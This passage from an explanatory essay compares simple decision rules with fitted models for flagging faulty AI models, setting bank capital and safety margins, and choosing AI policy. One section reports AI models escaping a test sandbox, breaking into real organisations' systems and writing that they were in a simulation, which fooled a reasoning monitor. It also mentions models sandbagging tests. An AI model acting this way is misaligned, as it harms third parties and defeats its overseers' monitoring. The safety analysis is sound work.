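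The team then compares two new models, one with only a breach and the other with an incident, high skill and odd reasoning. Neither failed the test, so the team moves to the next sign in the ranking, a breach, and starts by investigating the model that has one. A tally would put the other model first, by three signs to one.

A tree for the same data starts with the most valid sign, so the team first flags every model that failed the test, which are models 1 to 4, 6 and 7. None of the remaining six has a breach, so the team can skip that question and ask about incidents. It clears the models without an incident, then asks about high skill for the other two, flagging model 5 and clearing model 8. This tree has the same shape as the heart-attack tree. It catches every faulty model with one false alarm, but it would probably do worse on new models, because the team chose its questions using these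 twelve.

The fitted strategy is a regression that estimates a weight for each sign. The table below gives the weights from an ordinary linear regression on the twelve models, with a fault coded as 1 and no fault as 0. It also shows what the weights would have been if investigators had cleared model 6.

| Sign | Weight if model 6 is faulty | Weight if model 6 is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test | 0.89 | −0.11 |
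| Breach | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| Incident | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| High skill | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Odd reasoning | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the first version, a breach counts as evidence that a model is safe, and in the second, a failed test does. This happens because the two signs appear together or not at all in eleven of the twelve models, so only model 6 determines how the regression divides the weight between them. Logistic regression would do even worse here, pushing one of the two weights towards plus infinity and the other towards minus infinity.

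Clearing model 6 would also change the take-the-best ranking and might lead the team to raise the tally's threshold from two to three, but every warning sign would still count as evidence of a problem. The data are deliberately difficult for regression, but such overlap between warning signs is likely in practice because evaluators and red teams often look for the same behaviour.

### Equal weights against regression

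In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended what he called improper linear models, which add up several predictors using weights that nobody has optimized. The simplest kind weights every predictor equally. An equally weighted sum of ten variables had a correlation of 0.60 with the grades of 90 graduate students in Illinois. A regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the grades of the students used to fit it, but only 0.57 with those of new students.

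Regression did better than equal weights in another of his examples, which used 11 scales from a personality test to tell neurosis from psychosis in 861 patients. It scored 0.46 on new cases, against 0.34 for equal weights. This example had about 78 patients per scale, compared with nine students per variable in the Illinois data. The course notes *Model complexity* attribute the success of equal weights largely to the trade-off between bias and variance, which fits with regression doing better when it has more cases per variable.

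Dana and Dawes (2004) used simulations and real data to estimate how large a sample regression needs. They recommended about 100 cases per predictor, unless the predictions are much more accurate than is usual in social science. At that rate, a laboratory with five warning signs would need about 500 past models. That threshold depends on the conditions they simulated, though, and equal weights can perform quite differently under narrower, more realistic conditions.

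Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) tested take-the-best on 20 data sets. These came from fields including psychology, transportation and biology, according to *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics* (2018). They fitted each method to half of the objects in a data set, then used it to judge which of two objects in the other half scored higher on a measure such as price or population. Regression fitted the first half best, with 77% correct, compared with 75% for take-the-best and 73% for tallying. On the other half, take-the-best got 71% correct, tallying 69% and regression 68%.

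The differences are small, and the design helped the simple rules a little. The researchers split each predictor at its median into high and low, which discarded detail that a regression could have used. The result also depends on sample size. Parpart, Jones and Love reanalyzed the house-price data, which cover 22 houses and ten predictors, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). Take-the-best did better after training on 20 pairs of houses, but regression did better after training on 100. In *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019), a Bayesian version of the rule beat logistic regression on three of four data sets, but on car mileage logistic regression was better at every training size except the smallest.

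Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), ran a larger test, with 63 data sets of 13 to 601 objects each. They added training pairs one at a time and tracked how accuracy improved. With very few pairs, tallying generally did best. After training on half of the objects, the order was different:

| Method | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree fitted by a standard algorithm | 74.6% |
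| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single best sign | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Tallying works well with little data because it only requires knowing which way each sign points, and a few cases are usually enough to learn that. Suppose a sign points the right way in 80% of cases. After one informative case, the chance of having learned its direction is 80%, and the chance of judging a new case correctly is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. After three informative cases, these figures rise to 90% and 74%. More data can't raise the accuracy above 80%. An AI safety team usually doesn't even need these cases, because it already knows that a breach is a bad sign.

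### Predicting which banks would fail

The closest published case to the laboratory's problem is bank supervision, where regulators also have many indicators and few failures. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech at a central bankers' conference, Haldane and Madouros (2012) looked at about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets, 37 of which failed in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, regulators relied mainly on a capital ratio that weighted each kind of asset by its risk. This ratio did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total unweighted assets, averaged 1.2 percentage points lower in the failed banks, a statistically significant difference.

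Aikman and colleagues later extended this work to 11 indicators and 116 large banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. For each indicator, they found the cutoff that gave the largest gap between the hit rate (the share of failed banks it flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of surviving banks it flagged). The gap was about 0.4 for the leverage ratio, about 0.2 for the risk-weighted capital ratio, and about 0.14 for a detailed measure of how stable a bank's funding was. These gaps are somewhat inflated because they were measured on the same banks used to set the cutoffs.

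The authors then built a tree by hand from four of the best indicators:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If yes, red flag.
2. Is the bank's market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If yes, red flag.
3. Is its wholesale funding (money borrowed from other institutions and markets) below $177 billion? If yes, green flag.
4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits? If yes, red flag. If no, green flag.

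The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed government support, had a leverage ratio of 1.7% and got a red flag at the first question. A regression would have weighed that ratio against the bank's good scores on market value and loans. The American bank Wachovia got a green flag at the last question, but none of the four questions covered its large holdings of risky mortgages, which contributed to its downfall.

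Across all the banks, the tree had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, compared with 74% and 35% for the leverage ratio alone. With 42 failures and 74 survivors, the tree would catch about three more failing banks but raise about 11 more false alarms. The tree scores better only if a regulator gives the hit rate nearly twice as much weight as the false-alarm rate.

Aikman and colleagues compared trees with regression on new cases by fitting both to a random 70% of the banks and testing them on the other 30%, repeating this 1,000 times. Logistic regression beat a tree built by an algorithm when both used all four indicators, but the tree tended to do better when wholesale funding was left out. A hand-built tree did slightly better than the algorithm's in both versions, but the researchers already knew which banks had failed when they ordered its questions. All the methods also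 used indicators chosen for their performance on the full set of banks, including those later held out for testing. Aikman and colleagues fairly conclude that the tree and the regression performed comparably.

The advantage of simple rules was clearer in an experiment that Haldane and Madouros ran on about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. They fitted a regression with five indicators to a random sample of 100 banks, used it to predict failures among 4,279 others, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The regression did worse than each of its five indicators used alone, and worse than assigning every bank the average failure rate. With a sample of 1,000 banks, it beat the average rate but still did worse than a single measure of liquidity.

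About one bank in 19 failed, so a sample of 100 would contain only about five failures, roughly one for each weight. A laboratory judging its own sample size should therefore count cases of the rarer outcome. If only three of its 50 past models had serious faults, it has much less information about the weights than a sample of 50 would seem to provide.

The results for the same American banks are also a reason not to rely on a single indicator. Among these banks, the risk-weighted capital ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not, the reverse of the result for large banks. This may be because American regulators already limited leverage, so banks that wanted more risk had to take it in ways the leverage ratio did not measure.

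### When a simple rule gives up nothing

Take-the-best makes exactly the same decisions as a weighted sum with the correct weights if each sign outweighs all the lower-ranked signs combined. In that case, estimating the weights has no benefit. Weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition because 16 is more than 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, and so on down the list. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, use this fact to write take-the-best as a formula in which the weights double with each step up the ranking. A team can roughly check the condition by asking its experts whether a failed test alone would worry them more than all the other signs together.

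The weights also don't matter when one option is at least as bad on every sign and worse on one. Model 1 in the example has every warning sign that model 4 has, plus an incident, so any weighted sum with positive weights ranks it as more worrying, as do a tally and take-the-best. The fitted regression might not, because its weights can be negative. If model 6 were faulty, the regression would rate a model with only a breach as safer than a model with no signs.

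Both conditions assume that the signs should be combined in a weighted sum, which is sometimes wrong. High skill may be harmless in a model that follows instructions but dangerous in one that doesn't. A tree can account for this by having evaluators check skill only after an incident, whereas a tally adds the same point for high skill whether or not the model follows instructions.

### Simple rules as extreme shrinkage

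Parpart and colleagues argue that the reason simple rules succeed also makes them second best. They start with a Bayesian regression in which the direction of each warning sign's effect is known and the prior favors weights close to zero. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink, but the ratios between them approach one. Only the ratios matter when comparing two options, so at the extreme the regression makes the same choices as a tally. They derive take-the-best in a similar way, by shrinking only the part of the regression that adjusts for overlap between signs.

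Researchers tried about 20 strengths of shrinkage, from almost none to enough to reproduce the simple rules, on Czerlinski and colleagues' 20 data sets, training on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. When the methods had to learn the direction of each sign from 10 or 20 pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 data sets and tallying beat it on 11, but an intermediate amount of shrinkage did best on all 20. When the researchers supplied the directions in advance, regression beat tallying even with 10 training pairs. Much of tallying's advantage in earlier tests may therefore have come from regressions that got a sign's direction wrong. A laboratory can easily prevent that mistake by forbidding negative weights for signs that plainly indicate danger.

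Advocates of simple rules dispute the Bayesian reading. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* argues that when nobody knows the possible outcomes in advance, the best solution is ill-defined and estimated probabilities may be meaningless. That is a fair point about new kinds of failure, but it doesn't favour a tally over moderate shrinkage, because both depend on the same list of signs and the same past cases.

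In practice, a laboratory has to choose the strength before it sees the new cases. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength by looking at results on the test pairs, so their experiment shows that a good setting exists but not how to choose it in advance.

### When the amount of shrinkage must be estimated

How much this matters can be calculated in a simplified case. Let the true weights of five signs differ from one another with a standard deviation of τ, and let each estimated weight have an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. The James–Stein method, a standard way of setting the amount of shrinkage from the data, looks at how far apart the estimates are. If S is the sum of the squared distances of the five estimates from their average, the method moves each estimate towards that average by the fraction

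2σ²/S (or all the way, if this is more than 1)

Estimates that are close together could easily differ by chance, so they shrink a lot. The table gives the average total squared error in the five weights, in units of σ².

| Method | τ = σ/3 | τ = σ | τ = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.4 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Separate estimates, no shrinkage | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Shrinkage, best amount known | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
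| Shrinkage, amount estimated | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

If the team knew the best amount of shrinkage, it would never do worse than with equal weights, as Parpart and colleagues say. When it has to estimate the amount, equal weights are better unless τ is more than about 0.8σ, because five estimates are too few to tell reliably whether the spread between them is real. The calculation also favors shrinkage by assuming that the team knows σ and that the errors are independent, which isn't true of overlapping signs like the failed test and the breach.

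With a dozen cases split evenly between faulty and sound models, and signs that explain about a third of the variation, σ would be roughly a quarter even if the signs did not overlap. To justify estimated shrinkage, the true weights would then have to vary by about 0.2, as they would if one sign raised the chance of a fault by 10 percentage points and another raised it by 50. Differences that large are possible, but a team that expected them could probably tell which sign was stronger without running a regression.

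A team with only a dozen cases may be able to get some of the benefit of shrinkage without estimating its strength from them. In Parpart and colleagues' tests, the best strength for a given data set was roughly the same with 10, 20 and 115 training pairs, so one option is to use a strength that worked on a larger set of similar cases. Such a set may be hard to find for AI incidents.

The other is to make a wrong setting less harmful. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

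squared prediction errors + θ × squared distance of the weights from a starting guess

where θ sets the strength of the shrinkage. The usual starting guess is zero for every weight, so a θ that is far too large leaves a model that can only guess. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used a tally or take-the-best as the starting guess instead. With too much shrinkage, the model then turns into a working simple rule. They trained it on 50 pairs from each of the same 20 data sets, and on 100 cases from a set of breast tumours described by nine features. In both tests it stayed accurate at every strength they tried, while standard ridge regression got worse at high strengths.

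The method uses the same data twice, once to fit the simple rule and again to fit the regression, which can make the result look more certain than it is. A safety team could avoid this by writing down its tally rule before looking at past cases, since it already knows which way each sign points.

For a team with about a dozen past models, a tally is the best starting point. Overlapping signs should share a single point so that a fault that shows up in two similar tests isn't counted twice. A tally with a threshold of two would clear a model whose only warning sign was very serious, so the team should flag any model with such a sign before counting, as the first question of the heart-attack tree does for patients. As cases accumulate, the team can let the weights move away from the tally, with θ set high at first. Şimşek and Buckmann's results suggest that this will usually improve accuracy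 only modestly. After training on half of each data set, logistic regression was only about two percentage points more accurate than tallying.

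## Setting safety margins against rare, large losses

A team that combines warning signs gets some feedback, because investigators eventually learn which models were faulty. Someone who sets a reserve against disasters gets much less, because in most years nothing goes wrong and a reserve that is far too small looks the same as one large enough. Banks have long had to set such reserves, and their records on borrowers go back far enough to compare a simple rule with a fitted model.

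### Fixed charges against a re-estimated model

A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Basel I, the international rules of 1988, required a bank to hold £8 of capital for every £100 it lent to a company, however risky the company was. Basel II, the 2004 revision, offered a short table of fixed requirements, from £1.60 for borrowers with the best credit ratings to £12 for those with the worst. Banks could instead use a model, in which they estimated the probability that borrowers with a given rating would default within a year and a formula turned that probability into a capital requirement that should cover losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

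Aikman and colleagues compared all three methods using annual default rates for corporate bonds of each rating from 1920 to 2011. They drew ten-year blocks from this record at random and joined them, so that bad years stayed clustered as in the original data. They built 100 histories of 100,000 years each and applied them to a loan portfolio like those of four large British banks. The model estimated each default probability as the average default rate over the previous five years, the shortest window the rules allow.

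The table shows the share of years in which losses exceeded capital.

| Loans | Model with five-year window | Single fixed charge | Fixed charges by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated BB | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rated B | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Rated CCC to C | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0% | 0% |

On the whole portfolio, the model failed ten times as often as intended, while the fixed charges never failed. But all ten million simulated years are rearrangements of the same 92 real ones, so this shows only that the charges would have covered the crises in that record, which may not include the worst possible crisis.

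The comparison was also unequal because the model held, on average, only two-thirds as much capital as the fixed charges, and holding more capital always reduces failures. Aikman and colleagues therefore rescaled the charges for each rating to match the model's average capital and reran the test. The fixed charges still did better. In the original test, the single charge for B-rated loans also failed less often than the model, while using two-thirds as much capital as the model.

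Suppose a bank loses £1 per £100 of loans in a calm year and £10 in a crisis, and crises strike at random in one year out of 20. A model sets the bank's capital at seven times its average loss over the last five years. After five calm years, the bank holds £7 per £100 of loans, which is too little for a crisis. If one of the five years was a crisis, the average loss is £2.80 and the bank holds £19.60, usually through several more calm years. Its capital averages £10.15 over the long run. Holding that amount every year would cover every crisis, but the model's capital falls short in 77% of crises, those that follow five calm years (0.95⁵).

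Now suppose a crisis costs £16. The long-run average under the model rises to £12.25, and a fixed charge at that level fails in every crisis. The model still fails in 77% of crises, so it is the better method. A similar reversal occurred in the simulation for the riskiest loans, those rated CCC to C. Charges of £8 or £12 were far too low for them, and the model failed less often because it required two to three times as much capital.

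So a fixed charge needs to be high enough. The rerun with equal capital avoided the problem of choosing a level by using averages from the complete simulation, which no regulator could have known in advance. The rerun is good evidence that swings in the model's charge did harm, but it doesn't show that a regulator would have chosen the right fixed level.

Default losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme years are more common than under a normal distribution with the same average and variance. Aikman and colleagues also ran the methods on artificial losses. As they made the tails fatter, keeping the average and variance constant, the model tended to perform worse.

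### A floor under the model

Lengthening the model's data window to roughly 20 years brought its failure rate to the intended one year in 1,000. However, a long window makes the model slow to respond if the economy changes permanently.

Aikman and colleagues got better results with the short window when they added a floor. The model set the charge as before, but its estimated default probability could not fall below half the historical rate for that class of loan. Loans rated AA to B then had no failures, generally with less capital than the fixed charges by rating required. For the riskiest loans, the floor cut the number and size of failures by about a third. The model reduced capital by distinguishing safe loans from risky ones, and the floor kept capital from falling too low after a few calm years.

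This hybrid performed best in the study, but the test favoured it. The historical rates used to set the floor presumably came from the same long record as the simulated histories, whereas a regulator with only five years of data would have had to guess the floor. The simulation also leaves out banks' reactions, such as moving into the riskiest loans within a coarse category. Some regulators have nevertheless adopted floors. After some banks' models cut the share of a mortgage that counts towards capital requirements to as little as 5%, Sweden set a minimum of 25% and Norway set one of 35%.

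### What a safety factor covers

Engineers face a similar choice when they decide how strong to make a beam. With a safety factor of 2, they make it twice as strong as the expected load requires. In probabilistic design, they estimate how much loads and strengths vary, then make the beam just strong enough to keep the chance of failure below a target.

Suppose the load on a beam averages 100 units, and the load and the beam's strength each have a standard deviation of 10. To keep the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, the average strength must be 153 units. A safety factor of 2 requires 200. If corrosion, which nobody included in the calculation, then removes 30% of the strength, the 153-unit beam drops to 107 units and has about a one in three chance of failing. The 200-unit beam drops to 140 and has a chance of about 1 in 400.

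Part of this advantage comes from having more reserve, as in the first bank comparison. An engineer calculating with a much stricter target would also have arrived at 200 units. The methods differ when measurements improve. If better data halved both standard deviations, the calculated strength would fall to 126 units, although the risk of corrosion had not changed. The safety factor would still require 200. A calculated margin shrinks as the measured uncertainties shrink, even if the unmeasured ones stay the same.

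Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic risk assessment and safety factors. They find probabilistic assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure. But in most applications, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure, and they consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. *Reliability based structural design* notes that a Bayesian analysis should in principle handle every uncertainty, yet in practice engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it.

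Meeting a safety factor does not prove that a structure is safe. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) treats such rules as ways to decide with incomplete data, not as tests of whether the decision was right. A safety factor protects only against failures that use up the extra strength it provides. Doubling a beam's strength helps if the beam corrodes, but not if the builder forgets to bolt it to the wall. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argue that gross errors in design or construction are the greatest risk to the public, and that focusing too much on the size of safety factors hides this.

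### Margins in the EU's code for AI

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced AI models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code must define levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and leave a safety margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

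- The danger itself may grow, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because the tests did not bring out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail, because someone gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

The code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not set a width. Before release, developers must give the EU's AI Office a report detailing their margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

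Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers "often fail to incorporate safety margins" when they apply their capability thresholds. A developer that sets a threshold at the level judged dangerous, with no margin, assumes that its tests are accurate, its safeguards will hold and the model will not improve after release. Copying the bank model with a longer window would not help with catastrophes that have no past cases, such as losing control of an AI system.

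### An open connection nobody had checked

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

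In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

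A wider safety margin on a capability score probably would not have prevented these break-ins. The models relied largely on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so less capable models might have succeeded too. The missing protection was a second layer of defence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one, the configuration of the test environment.

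Anthropic says its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tested a model in a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, so a risk model fitted to its earlier test results would have had no data on this failure. Misconfiguration is a familiar danger, though, and the safeguards Anthropic describes don't require an estimate of how often someone will misconfigure a test. It lists checks that could have caught the problem, including validating every route to the internet before testing and monitoring the logs in real time. Its new rules require outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state in the prompt what is off limits, and run a monitor that can end the exercise.

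If two barriers each fail in one run out of 100, they fail together in one run out of 10,000 only if their failures are independent. Anthropic found a case where they might not be when it checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. A block on outside connections would not have depended on what the model wrote.

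In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but by September it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. Sealing the test environment would have been enough if the July diagnosis were complete. If the September diagnosis is right, the same behaviour could cause harm wherever another barrier failed. A developer should therefore keep its precautions broad until it understands an incident well.

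### A margin for tests that understate ability

Tests can also understate what a model can do, especially if the testers try less hard than a determined attacker would. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers, for instance by giving the model better tools, more computing time or extra training. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

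Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks under the best elicitation. The developer retested six earlier models some months after release, with better tools and more attempts, and their scores rose by 10, 18, 7, 6, 4 and 9 percentage points. The developer must now choose the score in ordinary testing at which it will add safeguards to a new model.

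| Method | Margin | Adds safeguards at |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution fitted to the last three gains | 10 points | 50% |
| Normal distribution fitted to all six gains | 17 points | 43% |
| Largest gain so far | 18 points | 42% |

Both fitted margins are meant to cover 95% of future gains, yet neither would have covered the 18-point gain that already happened. The estimate from the last three gains has the same weakness as the bank model's five-year window. Correcting the estimate from all six gains for the small sample would raise it to about 20 points, but it would still depend on gains following a normal distribution.

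Using the largest past gain doesn't require that assumption. If the next gain comes from the same source as the other six, each of the seven is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a 1 in 7 chance of exceeding 18 points. That is a weak guarantee. The developer would need 19 past retests to lower the chance to 1 in 20, and 999 to match the banks' target of 1 in 1,000.

With six retests, a developer could reasonably set the margin at the corrected estimate or the largest past gain, whichever is larger. That gives a margin of 20 points now and prevents a run of small gains from reducing it below 18. A model that deliberately underperformed could still show a larger gap than any before it, because the earlier retests would no longer be comparable. The margin also doesn't allow for safeguards that fail, so the developer would have to test the safeguards separately.

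### What a margin costs

A safety margin usually turns out to be unnecessary. A new model that scored 45% would need a gain of at least 15 points to reach the dangerous level, and only one of the six earlier models gained that much. In about five cases out of six, the developer would have added safeguards that it didn't need. If the safeguards cost $20 million and fully prevented an average loss of $1 billion, they would be worth adding whenever the chance of danger was above 2%, so a chance of one in six would easily justify them. If the loss were $100 million, the break-even chance would be 20%, so the margin would be too wide for this model.

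Safety margins can also add up. The Technical University of Munich's project *Structural design code of the 21th century* studies the "hidden safety" that comes from conservative simplifications in building codes. This could happen in AI if testers round a score up, the risk team assumes the most skilled attacker, and management then lowers the threshold. Each step may be sensible, but nobody has chosen the total margin, so it helps to record every allowance in one place.

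Precautions can also slow safety work. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Pausing the tests reduced the danger they posed but delayed information about what the models could do.

### Evidence for narrowing a margin

As the bank simulation showed, a period without large losses is poor evidence that a safety margin can be narrowed. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* describes the same problem with buildings. Most structures never collapse, so engineers generally don't know how much reserve strength they have, though they can easily observe how pipes and spillways perform in service. Learning about a reserve that ordinary use never draws on requires deliberate testing.

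A developer can better estimate how far its tests understate a model's ability by arranging more retests, preferably by outside teams who try hard to beat its score. If 19 retests of comparable models produced no gain above 8 points, the developer would have good grounds for cutting its margin to about 8 points. It would have to widen the margin again if it changed its training method, because the old retests might not apply to the new models.

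Developers can test barriers by planting faults. A developer could secretly leave a connection open to a harmless imitation of the internet and see whether its checks caught the mistake. If the checks caught all 59 planted faults in a series of such tests, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. Anthropic's rules for outside testers include a version of this test, in which the model first tries to escape from the test environment under close supervision and without internet access.

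Better behaviour in simulations is weaker evidence. When Anthropic recreated the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to real systems. Even if the drop carried over fully, a 30% rate would still be too high to justify removing a barrier.

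## Choosing a policy when the models disagree

A safety margin is useful when people agree on which direction is dangerous. Governments deciding whether to slow AI development often lack that agreement. In some credible models, a delay saves lives because researchers use the time to make AI safer, but in others more people die because cures and other benefits arrive later.

The table shows invented payoffs for three policies under two such models. Policy A is to build advanced AI as fast as possible, B is to ban it for decades, and C is to build it but pause for a few years before releasing it widely. Fast development is safe in model 1 and dangerous in model 2.

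| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Expected value at even odds | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −50 | 25 | −50 | 110 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 35 | 10 | 90 |
| C | 70 | 45 | 57.5 | 45 | 30 |

Expected value weights each payoff by the probability of its model. Maximin picks the policy with the best worst payoff. Minimax regret measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy under the same model, then picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. A's regret under model 2, for example, is 60 − (−50) = 110. All three rules pick C.

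Officials don't have to agree on even odds to choose C. If *p* is the probability of model 1, the expected values are:

- A: 150*p* − 50
- B: 60 − 50*p*
- C: 45 + 25*p*

C beats B when *p* is above 0.20 and beats A when *p* is below 0.76. An official who thinks model 1 is 30% likely and a colleague who thinks it is 70% likely should both choose C.

### Robust Decision Making

Real problems involve far more than two models, and a good compromise like C may not be among the initial options. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making for such cases around 2000. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the method's aim as to improve decisions rather than predictions.

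Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, go through an early application. David Robalino and Lempert wanted to know whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. They worked as follows:

1. They built a simulation in which many different energy users make choices that affect the economy, and the economy affects their later choices.
2. They listed the policies: a tax, a subsidy, or both.
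3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain input. They fixed carbon dioxide before industrialization at 280 parts per million, but let the elasticity of growth with respect to energy costs vary from 0 to 0.1.
4. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to stand in for the full range of futures.
5. They found the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and calculated each policy's regret in each future.
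6. They looked for the conditions under which each policy did well. Adding a subsidy could beat the tax alone if users had different preferences and the new technology either benefited from economies of scale or taught its users about it.
7. They searched the full range of inputs for futures in which the favoured policy failed. An analyst who finds one can change the policy and start again.

Robalino and Lempert also returned to probabilities at the end of their analysis. They found the combined policy preferable when severe climate damage and such departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. This is the same kind of result as the range from 0.20 to 0.76 for policy C.

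Finding a robust policy this way is complicated, even though the policy itself may be simple. Comparing three policies in 1,611 futures takes nearly 5,000 runs of a simulation that someone first has to build. The method doesn't rely on a single best estimate, but it still depends on the ranges and on the structure of the simulation. A team using it for AI would need to simulate how new capabilities lead to harm, which experts disagree about.

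There is also little evidence that the method leads to better results. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that this claim would need empirical testing. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that later studies examined how people use and perceive the tools, because the long-run effects of the decisions are not yet known.

### Interest-rate rules tested in rival models

Central banking is a better test, because economists have several competing models of the same economy. In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (1999), Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams compared rules for setting interest rates in four models of the US economy.

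Their simple rule changed the interest rate based on how far the economy's output was from its capacity and how far the past year's inflation was from the target. More complicated rules also responded to other variables and to earlier values of output and inflation. The researchers tuned each rule in one model to keep output and inflation as stable as possible without letting interest rates swing too much, then ran it in the other three models.

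The simple rule came close to the best achievable result in all four models. The complicated rules did hardly any better in the model used to tune them and typically did poorly in the others. This resembles overfitting a flexible curve to a small sample, except that these rules fitted the peculiarities of a model instead of chance patterns in data.

The simple rule was still fitted, since the researchers used a model to choose how strongly it should respond to each gap, but it had fewer numbers to get wrong. All four models also assumed that people form rational expectations about the future. In *Robust monetary policy with competing reference models* (2003), Levin and Williams tested a more varied set of models, including one in which expectations depend only on the past. Rules designed for one model could do very badly in another. Levin and Williams found a rule that worked in all the models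 if the central bank cared about both output and inflation, but they found no such rule if it cared only about inflation.

For AI policy, this supports testing a proposal in models built by people who disagree with its supporters. It gives less support to simplicity itself, because a simple policy can also fail when the models differ enough. Central banks can correct a bad rule after a few quarters of poor inflation figures, whereas a government might get no second chance after a disastrous AI launch.

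### The argument for robust satisficing

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as an alternative to maximizing expected value. A decision maker defines a good enough outcome, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad examine the case for this rule in long-term policy. In terms of the table, the argument runs:

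1. The evidence does not settle the probability of model 1. Suppose that it allows any value of *p* from 0 to 1.
2. It is unwise to choose the best policy for one guess if that policy does badly for many other values the evidence allows. An official who guesses 80% would choose A, which has a negative expected value if *p* is below one third.
3. Looking only at the most pessimistic value of *p* gives that value too much influence. A policy should get credit for doing well over more of the range.
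4. Doing well should mean meeting a fixed standard, because a policy can lose its place as the best option when someone adds a similar one.
5. The government should therefore choose the policy that meets the standard over the largest share of the range.

C's expected value meets a standard of 50 across 80% of the range, compared with 33% for A and 20% for B.

The fourth step comes from voting theory. Each value of *p* can be counted as a vote for the policy that does best at that value, which gives C 56% of the votes, A 24% and B 20%. If C is split into three versions with slightly different pauses, each the best over a third of C's range, each version gets about 19%, so A wins even though it hasn't improved. If each value of *p* instead counts as a vote for every policy that meets the standard at that value, the three versions don't take votes from each other.

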